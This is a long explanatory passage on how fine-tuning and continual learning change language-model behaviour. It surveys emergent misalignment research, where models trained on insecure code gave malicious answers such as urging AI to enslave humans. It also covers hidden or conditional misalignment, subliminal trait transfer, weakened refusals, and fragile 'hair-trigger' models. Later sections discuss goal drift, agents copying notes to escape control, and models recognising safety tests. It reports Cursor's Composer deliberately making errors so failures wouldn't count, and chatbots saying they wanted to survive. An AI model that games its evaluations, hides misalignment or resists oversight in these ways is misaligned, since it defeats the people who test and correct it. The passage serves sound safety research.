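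Engram's main claim is that a model that already knows a team's work doesn't have to keep searching for and rereading documents. Biderman says this takes up to 100 times fewer tokens. He also says such a model can answer within 100 tokens where the best general models would use 100,000, which would be 1,000 times fewer. He doesn't name a test for either figure.

Savings of this size are possible in principle, but they are useful only if the answers stay accurate, and the published results on accuracy are less encouraging. With Doc-to-LoRA, the model scored more than a sixth lower than it did when reading the documents, and SCoL's model performed worse after 100 updates than before the first. Engram may have better methods, but customers would need to compare its accuracy on their own documents, after months of updates, with that of an ordinary model with a good search tool.

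The founders propose to keep some information outside the weights. Biderman accepts that constantly changing facts are hard to store in them, and Engram's models still use external documents and tools. Engram needs direct access to a model's weights, so it can work most easily with open models. A customer who prefers a closed model would need its developer to cooperate.

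## How narrow training data changes behaviour elsewhere

A firm that fine-tunes a model on code for the Gustline library wants to change how the model handles that one library. The training can also change what the model says about money or marriage, or which requests it refuses, even if no training example covers those subjects. This differs from forgetting a skill, because the model may stay just as capable while its behaviour gets worse.

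### Why a narrow lesson can spread

The simplified model from the section on weight updates shows how this can happen. Suppose the network represents a coding request as the list (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a request for personal advice as (0.8, 0, 0.6). The first number stands for what all requests to an assistant have in common, the second for code and the third for advice. The overlap between the two lists is 0.64, so an update that raises the score of a careless answer by 1 on coding requests raises it by 0.64 on requests for advice.

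An update to the code-specific weight alone would not affect advice, but it would have to change that weight by 1.67. The ordinary update fits the training data equally well while changing the weights by a total length of only 1. The training data contain no requests for advice, so the loss doesn't measure the ordinary update's side effect on advice.

Experiments on real networks also suggest that bad behaviour learned from narrow data tends to spread to other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn to behave badly on only one subject, but that general bad behaviour is a more stable solution and more efficient to learn. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that fitted the narrow data as well while behaving better elsewhere.

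Mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models may have spread in a similar way, since the model used the same weights with and without the Nerdy instructions.

### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. Neither the requests nor the answers mentioned the flaws. The researchers first reported the resulting effect, which they named emergent misalignment, in February 2025 and described it in *Nature* in 2026.

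The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including a claim that AIs should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband hire someone to kill him. On eight selected questions, another model rated 20% of its answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

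The eight questions probably exaggerate the effect. Betley and colleagues picked them because they produced interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Three comparison models help explain the cause. The first was trained on secure code for the same requests. The second was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its training data asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The third was trained to comply with harmful requests. None of them became broadly malicious in these tests. Since the second model saw the same code as the misaligned one, Betley and colleagues suggest that the intention implied by the answers matters. Giving a teacher a flawed example is helpful in a way that slipping the same flaw into a customer's program is not.

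The third comparison also shows that emergent misalignment differs from weakened refusals. The model trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers to innocent ones.

Training data that look harmless can also make a model misaligned. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then trained GPT-4o on the sequences without those instructions. The trained model gave misaligned answers, mostly when questions had a similar format to the training data. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found milder misalignment after training on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos.

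Training a model on false statements may carry a similar risk. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model against its own beliefs can induce misalignment. It builds on an earlier observation that training on invalid solutions to mathematics problems made a model more likely to behave maliciously. This matters for teaching a model new facts, because replacing Marsh with Okoro also contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. Including a date in the training text might help, because an answer that has changed since last year doesn't imply that anyone is lying.

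### A character inside the network

One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens an unpleasant one. Imitating this character lowers the training loss because it makes the bad answers more probable, but it also changes how the model answers unrelated questions.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They first reproduced the effect by training the model on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks GPT-4o's internal activity into features, each active on only some text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training and tested what happened when they turned each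 one up or down.

Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Several others related to sarcasm.

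In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

Turning a feature up shows that it can cause misalignment, but fine-tuning might cause it in another way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives more convincing evidence because it reports an intervention during training. Blocking one direction in the network's activity kept misalignment at about 0%, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data.

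A rival explanation is that fine-tuning weakens the good behavior that post-training added. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned lost more, which fits this explanation. But Betley and colleagues produced the effect in a pretrained model with no assistant training, and Wang and colleagues produced it in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Losing good behavior can't fully explain the effect in models that had little of it to lose. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the question as open, and notes that misalignment rates for identical answers change substantially with the choice of judge and threshold.

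### How often it happens

Many narrow updates have no such effect. Models trained on secure code, correct advice or popular tastes didn't become misaligned in the studies above, and even insecure code often doesn't cause misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights on secure and insecure code and compared their completions of 240 sentences. Only two models, both with over 200 billion weights, were clearly worse after insecure code in both runs. Other data can have a stronger effect. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, cite work that consistently produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion weights.

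Where the effect did appear, Schreiber and Goldstein found that it came late in training. The last checkpoint without measurable misalignment had learned 93% of the task on average, so a developer could stop training there. Betley and colleagues had concluded the opposite from a model with 32 billion weights, which kept getting better at the task after misalignment had begun to grow. The two results are compatible if most of the misalignment develops while the model learns the last few percent of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe when they found no statistically significant difference from the model trained on secure code, so they could have missed a small difference.

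### Reversing it, and hiding it

Fine-tuning on a small amount of good data seems to reverse the misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code after it had been trained on insecure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps. Some other kinds of bad behavior had not fully disappeared after 180 steps.

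Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw an even faster recovery, after about 40 examples of sound financial advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. This shows that a change in answer length can be mistaken for a change of character. It doesn't overturn the OpenAI result, because they tested only one model, with 14 billion weights.

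A more serious problem is that the usual test questions can miss misalignment that remains in a model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuned models on ordinary questions, then on the same questions formatted to resemble the training data. For models trained on insecure code, that meant asking for the answer inside a Python string. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

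| Training | Model | Ordinary questions | Questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | GPT-4o | about 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Insecure code for a stated educational purpose | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1 |

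Mixing in good data therefore hid much of the misalignment, while training on good data afterwards removed nearly all of it. The original comparison also needs qualifying, because the last row shows that a stated educational purpose doesn't fully protect GPT-4.1. The equivalent figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

These results change how to read Wang and colleagues' estimate of how much bad data a developer can tolerate. Misalignment appeared on ordinary questions once 75% of the code or 25% of the health advice was bad. But the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, when the model still passed every test.

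### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In these cases, someone who read the training data closely could find the flawed code or the bad advice. But Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can also pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which a teacher model is instructed to love cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any output that contains something other than numbers. A student model, which never sees the instruction, trains on the rest by ordinary SFT. The student then says "cat" more often than before when asked for its favorite animal.

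The effect works mainly when the teacher and the student start from the same weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for this. They measured how the instruction shifts the network's internal activity, h, on average over many prompts x:

v = mean of [h(instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

Adding v to the activations of a model without the instruction had much the same effect as giving it the instruction. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student in nearly the same direction, and cancelling that shift removed over half of the student's new preference.

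The vector makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes which digits it tends to produce, in a way specific to that network. Training on the digits pushes the student towards whatever internal shift makes those digits more probable. In a copy of the same network, that shift is the cat vector, so the student also acquires the preference for cats. In a different network, the cat vector affects digits differently, so training on the same digits doesn't push the student towards it. Blank and colleagues checked this with two model families, Qwen and OLMo. Applying OLMo's own vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the same instructions.

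Subliminal learning is also fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% afterwards, when the test used the same standing instructions as the training. When the test had no standing instructions, the trained model named wolves in 12.9% of its answers. The effect depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and vanished with full fine-tuning. Preferences for some animals, such as dolphins, never transferred. Demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

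### Training on a model's own outputs

Self-distillation always meets the condition for subliminal learning, because the teacher and the student come from the same model. If the teacher has an unwanted trait that the student lacks, perhaps because of something in the teacher's context, removing visible signs of the trait from the training text may not stop the student from learning it. For instance, when OpenAI filtered creature words out of its data, any trace of the Nerdy personality in the remaining text could still have affected a model that started from the same weights. OpenAI does not report testing this.

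A teacher without the trait can't pass it on, and a day of one user's corrections provides far fewer examples than these experiments used. But many of the automatic systems in the previous section train adapters, and researchers have found the effect in open models trained that way.

Training a model on its own text can also strengthen a habit it already has. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods that train a model to answer more consistently, using labels derived from its own outputs, on 108 models that already had a known fault. The training generally reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly), but it made sycophancy worse. A developer therefore can't assume that training on a model's own text is neutral, even though it usually limits forgetting.

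### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Even ordinary fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that this happens even when the data are harmless and the person training the model has no bad intentions.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on eight newer models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion weights. Of the 138 fine-tuned versions they produced, 84 complied with harmful requests at a rate at least ten percentage points higher than the original model's. The table covers the 105 versions made by training LoRA adapters on seven of the models.

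| Training data | Versions with weaker refusals | Median rise in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 21 of 21 | 22 |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 18 of 21 | 22 |
| Programming instructions (Code-Alpaca) | 15 of 21 | 15 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3 of 21 | – |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 0 of 21 | – |

Full fine-tuning on the first three datasets did more damage, and the resulting models complied with 41% to 84% of the harmful requests. My guess is that the datasets had different effects because a collection of varied requests, each with a helpful answer, fits the rule "always do what the user asks", while mathematics problems are too unlike harmful requests to change how the model responds to them. All three exceptions in the mathematics row came from one model, OLMo 2 13B.

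*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K substantially damaged its safety, whereas Cao and colleagues found almost no damage with the same model and data. The difference must come from the training settings or the safety tests. Long written reasoning in the solutions can also weaken refusals, as it did in Ren and colleagues' experiment.

The fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each original model's internal activity and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the classifiers separated the two kinds as well as before in all 138 versions. At the last position before the answer begins, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weaker refusals, compared with 87% in the others. Fine-tuning therefore left the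 recognition of harm intact but weakened its connection to refusing. The intact recognition resembles the hidden facts in the experiments on spurious forgetting, and it suggests that a developer could repair the damage without reteaching the model what is harmful.

### Mixing in safety data

The most obvious defence is to include refusals in the training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which making refusals about 5% of the data was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

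Fine-tuning on safety data can make a model refuse harmless requests. *DataRx* (2026) found that more safety data generally led to more of these refusals, and in some cases even made the model less safe, perhaps because the examples covered too few kinds of harm. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model with eight billion weights refused 32% to 36% of plainly harmless prompts after training only on difficult harmful ones. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts that looked suspicious reduced this to between 14% and 17%, but the share of attacks that succeeded on one test rose from 2.1% to 5.1% with the better choice of training prompts.

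Against emergent misalignment, the choice of examples matters more than the principle of mixing. Kaczér and colleagues found that randomly chosen general conversations gave only moderate protection and made answers less coherent. They did better by scoring each candidate example:

s = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / L_aligned

L is the average loss per token on the example's answer, measured under either the deliberately misaligned models or the original model. A small constant in the denominator keeps the score stable. If the loss is 1.5 for the misaligned models and 1.0 for the original, the score is 0.5. A high score means that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give that answer, so training on it pushes the model away from the bad character. Many top-scoring answers were refusals, which the researchers removed because they led to incoherent replies. Selecting examples this way gave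 the best overall results of the methods they compared, though Dubiński and colleagues' findings are a reason to test any mixture with questions that resemble the bad data.

A penalty on KL divergence from the original model also prevented emergent misalignment. But it made the model worse at learning an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic, because the penalty applies to wanted and unwanted changes alike.

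### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues propose a defence in which the developer trains the model on flawed data with an added instruction that asks for the flaw, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

The gradient formula suggests why this could work. Suppose the model gives a line of insecure code a probability of 0.05, so that training pushes its score up by 0.95. If the added instruction raises the probability to 0.60, the push is only 0.40. The instruction already accounts for much of the bad behavior, so training changes the weights less. The same effect may also explain why a stated educational purpose protected the comparison model.

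In a simple demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish mathematics answers written in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The evil-assistant instruction greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three different datasets, while the models still learned the narrow habits. Schreiber and Goldstein report that emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20% to 3%.

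The method depends on the instruction having an effect before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such instructions often failed to bring out the bad trait, possibly because the original model refused to follow them. Kaczér and colleagues found the method less effective in a model with 7 billion weights than in one with 32 billion.

The instruction can also become a trigger for the unwanted behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that, without inoculation, made it identify itself as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in a certain format. Inoculation brought this close to zero in most runs. But when they restored the training instruction ("When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character"), the rate was nearly 100%, and even the opposite instruction sometimes triggered the behaviour. In another experiment, the rate of misalignment under the exact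 training instruction was 21.6% when the model was trained on another model's flawed answers and 11.6% when it was trained on its own. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation when training its production models with reinforcement learning, where the training text also comes from the model itself.

### Persona vectors and character training

Persona vectors apply a similar idea to the network's activity. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a program can extract one automatically from a description of a trait. The model answers the same questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it, and the vector is the difference in average activity between the two cases.

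Developers can use the vector to monitor a trait during training or to check the data beforehand. *Knowingly Wrong* describes earlier work that found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a trait's vector and how strongly the model then showed that trait. The earlier work also proposed screening datasets for examples that would push a model toward an unwanted trait.

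A vector can also serve as a defence during training. Preventative steering adds the "evil" vector to the network's activity during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already produces the shift that the bad data would otherwise train into the weights, the weights don't have to change to produce it. Kaczér and colleagues found that this worked very well at preventing emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning and that answers stayed coherent. However, it also stopped models from learning the narrow habit in the data, and in reinforcement learning it could stop them from learning the task at all. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations hadn't checked refusals, although steering one behaviour is known to weaken others.

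In character training, the developer trains a good character directly by writing down the traits an assistant should have and training the model on text that expresses them. AI companies commonly do this in post-training, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version in *Open Character Training*. They gave three open-weight models 11 different characters, from humorous to malevolent, using a written list of principles and text in which the model reflects on itself. They report that this shaped the models more effectively and controllably than standing instructions or steering.

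If emergent misalignment comes from strengthening the wrong character, training a model to have a well-established good character might help it resist, and a developer could repeat that training after each update. But the results above give some reason to doubt this, because models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when Schreiber and Goldstein trained them on insecure code.

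## Testing a model whose weights keep changing

A developer who repeats character training after each update still has to check whether it worked, and test results from before the update can't show that. Safety testing normally assumes that users get the same weights the testers had. If a model trains every night, its weights differ from the tested ones after the first night.

### Why test results lose force

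The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains the problem with an invented coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and writes secure code by default. It then learns from its users for six months. The argument that the results no longer apply has three steps:

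1. A safety test describes the checkpoint that the testers had.
2. Every update replaces that checkpoint with another.
3. As updates accumulate, the result therefore becomes weaker evidence about the model in use.

A test describes a single checkpoint, but a similar problem can arise with fixed weights. A model that reads months of its own notes may behave differently than it did when tested without them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), part of a LessWrong series, points out that testers could write artificial notes but would struggle to imitate notes that build on one another over months of real work. Weight updates are harder to deal with than notes, mainly because nobody can read them.

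Every update changes the weights, but the effect on behaviour, which is what matters to users, varies a lot. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, training on general instructions weakened refusals but training on medical exam questions didn't, though both datasets looked harmless. An old test result may therefore still hold after one update but be badly wrong after another of about the same size.

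Small changes add up much faster when they all go in the same direction. Suppose each nightly update changes the share of harmful requests that a model refuses by 0.1 percentage points. If the changes go up and down at random, they mostly cancel, and the total change after 100 nights is typically about one point (0.1 × √100). If they all go the same way, the total is ten points.

Learning from users could push a model steadily in one direction. In one of the Oxford scenarios, users object when CodeBot refuses a request, and many of them have a good reason, such as testing their own company's security. A model that learns from user satisfaction would gradually become easier to persuade. CodeBot might also learn attack techniques from security researchers who discuss them legitimately, which would undermine the practice of leaving dangerous subjects out of pretraining data. It might even learn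 to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more carefully there than elsewhere.

These scenarios are hypothetical, and the Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale was still some way off for the most advanced models. It also worries that a model that learns from every interaction would learn from the tests. A developer can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off and not training the model on the test questions afterwards.

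Most of the automatic systems described earlier produce separate checkpoints, so somebody could in principle test each one before users get it, but this would take a lot of work. If a provider ran Sleep-Time Training for 1,000 customers, it would have 7,000 new checkpoints a week. Automatic tests might cover them all, but experts who check whether a model would help someone make biological weapons could examine only a few.

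### How goals might change

Repeated updates could also change a model's goals, meaning the outcomes its behaviour consistently promotes. The LessWrong post describes three ways this might happen.

The best-supported concern is training on data that nobody chose with conduct in mind. Before release, a developer can remove examples that teach bad habits, but a model that learns on the job trains on whatever the job involves. The post compares this to people who become less honest about their time because their employer rewards billable hours. OpenClaw-RL has already trained an agent to help a simulated student hide the use of AI. Emergent misalignment shows that such narrow training can affect unrelated answers, though often it doesn't. It is unknown whether months of ordinary office work would have this effect.

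A model might also reason about its goals and save its conclusions in notes or weight updates, where they could last beyond a single conversation. Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) argues that a new belief can change how a goal applies without changing the goal. For example, an agent that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AIs. It would then act quite differently, although nobody had changed its instructions.

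An agent could think hard about how to do a task without asking whether the task is worth doing, so it might not question its goals at all. The LessWrong post argues that planning already involves asking whether a smaller goal is worth pursuing, so agents will have the habit of questioning goals. According to the post, this habit may not extend to the model's most basic goals, but several things could extend it. Helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes conflict, and an agent may resolve the conflict by ranking one above the other. Developers may also ask the model to reflect on its goals. Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude that it hopes the model will examine its core values and come to endorse them.

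Such reflection could have good or bad results. The post uses Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for treating many old values as cases of one simpler value. Utilitarians do this when they reduce ordinary moral rules to maximising welfare. This reduction has led people to care more about animals, but an extreme version could justify killing everyone to end suffering.

The evidence for this in language models is weak. Herd mentions chatbots that called themselves "Nova" and said they wanted to survive, and models that drifted into radical statements during long conversations with each other. Herd hadn't checked these reports closely, and a model can produce such text by playing a role. Herd proposes giving agents one of the existing memory systems and seeing how their beliefs and values change in simulated, text-only settings. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap and would provide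 much better evidence than the anecdotes.

Goals could also spread between copies of a model that share notes or weight updates. If one copy picks up a bad habit and the provider merges its update into all the others overnight, every user could encounter the habit the next day. The post also cites an argument by Alex Mallen that this kind of spread favours some goals over others. A goal that involves influencing the future gives a model a reason to pass that goal on to later copies, while most other goals don't. The copies could therefore drift towards such goals even if they arose rarely.

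Some parts of this process already exist. Several coding agents may share one file of instructions, and some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post text online that brings out the same persona in other chats. In subliminal learning, a preference can pass between copies of a model through unrelated data. None of these cases involves a long-term goal spreading through shared weight updates, so that possibility remains a conjecture.

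The post's main proposal for all three risks is to keep updates bounded and readable. Bounded updates limit how far a model can move from the checkpoint that testers examined. Readable updates, such as notes in plain text, let a person or a monitoring program see what the model has concluded and remove it. However, an agent could copy its notes to another computer and start a new agent with them, which is much easier than stealing the weights.

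A developer who keeps updating a model's weights could add a little character training before each release, perhaps daily. The post expresses cautious optimism about this approach. Fast updates would also let a developer correct a newly discovered fault within a day instead of waiting for the next model. No experiment has tested repeated character training over a long series of updates.

The post predicts that companies will keep models with unbounded, unreadable updates mostly for internal use and release tested snapshots of them. Developers of open-weight models may be less careful, and if their models became more capable as a result, other companies would have a reason to follow. One commenter adds that an agent that learns on the job might gain control of its own reward, a risk the post left out. Cursor's Composer did a milder version of this when it deliberately made errors so that its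 failures wouldn't count.

### Models that differ only after the next update

Even a perfect test of today's checkpoint may not show how the model will behave after the next update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can give the same answer to every possible question and still behave differently after the same update.

Two models can give the same answers now but different answers after the same update. Similarly, 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12, but adding 1 to the first number in each gives 18 and 16. A network's answers depend on many weights working together, and different weights can produce the same answers. The effect of an update, however, depends on the weights the network had before it. A tester who sees only the answers therefore can't rule out that the next update will have a bad effect, no matter how many questions they ask.

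To show that this can happen in language models, the researchers made fragile versions of two small ones. They gave both the ordinary and fragile versions a single training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca. The table shows the results, in per cent, for Llama 3.2 with three billion weights.

| Test | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Fragile, before | Fragile, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
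| Safe answers to harmful requests | 97.5 | 97.3 | 95.4 | 8.5 |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 58.8 | 58.2 | 54.9 | 6.2 |
| Supposedly forgotten private facts revealed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The fragile versions looked normal until the update, then gave harmful or dishonest answers and revealed information about invented authors that they were supposed to have forgotten. The effect depended on the update. A step on Dolly, a different dataset of general instructions, reduced safe answers to 22.3%, but a step on school mathematics problems left them at 92.3%. With steps a tenth as large, the researchers couldn't produce a model that passed the tests before the update and failed them after it.

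Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces such models. Their comparison models hardly changed, apart from one that broke down entirely at the largest step size. The result limits what anyone can prove by questioning a model from outside, but it isn't evidence that safe models usually collapse after one update. The practical risk is greatest for a firm that downloads weights from a source it has little reason to trust and then fine-tunes them on its own data. Such a firm could test the planned update on a copy first. The test would have to use data similar to the firm's own, since a trial on mathematics problems would have missed the fault in Llama.

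### Safeguards for repeated updates

The most familiar safeguard is regression testing, which means repeating the same tests after every update to see whether anything has become worse. Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. If a model refuses 95% of 500 harmful prompts, chance alone can easily move the measured rate by a point, enough to hide a decline of 0.1 points a night. After 100 nights, a comparison with the original checkpoint would show a drop of ten points.

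Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that appeared mainly when a question resembled the training data. A fixed set of ordinary questions can miss this, so a developer could add questions in the style of each new batch of data. But tests only reveal faults that somebody has thought to measure, which is why they didn't prevent the release of the flattering version of GPT-4o.

The Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state and evaluating it again if it drifts further. Choosing a measure of drift is difficult. KL divergence has predicted forgetting better than the distance the weights have moved, but an average over many prompts can obscure a serious change. Suppose a model used to refuse a certain request with probability 0.99 and now complies with probability 0.99. The KL divergence for that prompt is about 4.5, but if it is one prompt in a thousand and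 nothing else has changed, the average is 0.0045. The harmless shift from "Yes" towards "Correct" in the earlier example scored 0.09, 20 times as much. A developer should therefore measure drift on dangerous requests separately.

Update logs, another of the Initiative's proposals, would record what a model learned and when, which would help a developer trace a new fault to the data that caused it. But if the model were trained on users' conversations, the logs would contain private information, and keeping them would conflict with promises to delete it.

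A developer who keeps a log and old checkpoints can also go back to a version from before the fault. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in about a day. Rollback discards everything useful the model has learned since, and it doesn't remove text that the faulty model wrote. If that text has entered the training data, as mentions of goblins did at OpenAI, the fault may return with a later update.

Separate adapters make rollback easier because the developer can remove one update and keep the others. The Initiative hopes to go further and keep safety behaviour in a stable part of the model while another part learns. But it says that nothing in current models separates the weights responsible for safety from the rest. Freezing the original weights and training an adapter doesn't create that separation, and most of the models whose refusals weakened in Cao and colleagues' study were trained this way.

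A more ambitious idea is to check the model's internal features instead of its answers. The Initiative argues that an ordinary test result may not hold once the weights change, and suggests checking after each update that the model's safeguards are still in place. If researchers knew which 50 features produced refusals, a program could check those each time, which would take less computation than trying thousands of prompts. It might also give an earlier warning, since the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o became more active before the model failed any test.

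Such a check can also give false reassurance. Cao and colleagues' models still recognised harmful requests at the end of the user's message even when their refusals had weakened, so a program that checked only that position would have approved all of them. The Initiative accepts that researchers don't yet have mature methods for following features through repeated updates.

### Keeping the released file unchanged

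*In-Cell Learning* notes that a released model's benchmark reports, safety reviews and official approvals all refer to one exact file. An ordinary update produces a different file, so the developer has to get all of them again. The paper's method adds knowledge while keeping the released file exactly recoverable.

One method of updating a model relies on rounding. To save space, developers often release models with each weight rounded to one of 16 values, which takes four bits. Suppose three neighbouring values are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Any number between 0.35 and 0.45 rounds to 0.4, so training can move a weight from 0.4 to 0.43 and rounding will still produce the released value. The method keeps every weight it changes within such an interval. The update is a separate file of small differences, and subtracting it restores the original model.

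These intervals have a surprising amount of room. The researchers wrote 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts into published Qwen and Gemma models. But each update uses up some of the room. In one group of experiments, a model could absorb about 2.3 to 3.4 times as much over its lifetime as in its first update. After that, the developer has to round the updated weights and release them as a new version, with a new file to approve.

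Approval of the released model still doesn't cover the updated one. The researchers say that the two models compute different things, and they don't claim that the earlier validation carries over. In one series of updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 8.2 points after just the first batch of facts. Limiting each weight also doesn't guarantee a limit on behaviour. When the researchers forced the weights from a failed training run into the permitted intervals, the resulting model was useless, with a perplexity of about two million.

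The method does allow an exact rollback and provide a fixed version for comparison. A regulator could check that a company hadn't replaced the approved file, but would still have to test the model with its updates applied.

### How European law treats modified models

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

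A model legally remains the same model when its original provider updates it. According to the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main pretraining run and includes all the provider's later work on it, before and after release. The provider must keep the documentation up to date. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must assess that risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions.

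The Initiative says that current rules, including the AI Act, focus on what happens before deployment. The duty of continuous assessment partly addresses this for these models. But the guidelines don't specify how many updates may pass between thorough checks, so a provider that releases a checkpoint every few hours would have to decide what is reasonable.

Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. When a company fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, it may be unclear which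 of them modified it, and the Commission considers who controls the weights.

A company that passes the threshold normally has to document only its own changes and training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company also takes on the safety duties and must notify the Commission.

Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to this threshold. Meta trained the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. The computation needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so another company would have to train it on about five trillion more to reach the threshold. The 455 million tokens of the EntiGraph experiment would be about 0.003% of the original 15 trillion. A firm that trained the model on a million tokens every night would need almost 14,000 years to reach five trillion.

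The Commission deliberately set a high computation threshold because, as its *General FAQ* explains, most developers should be able to build on existing models without heavy regulation. That is reasonable for a firm that wants its assistant to know the Gustline manual. But computation is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples. The guidelines justify the safety duties for large modifications partly by arguing that the original provider couldn't foresee their risks, but emergent misalignment suggests that the risks of small modifications can be hard to foresee too.

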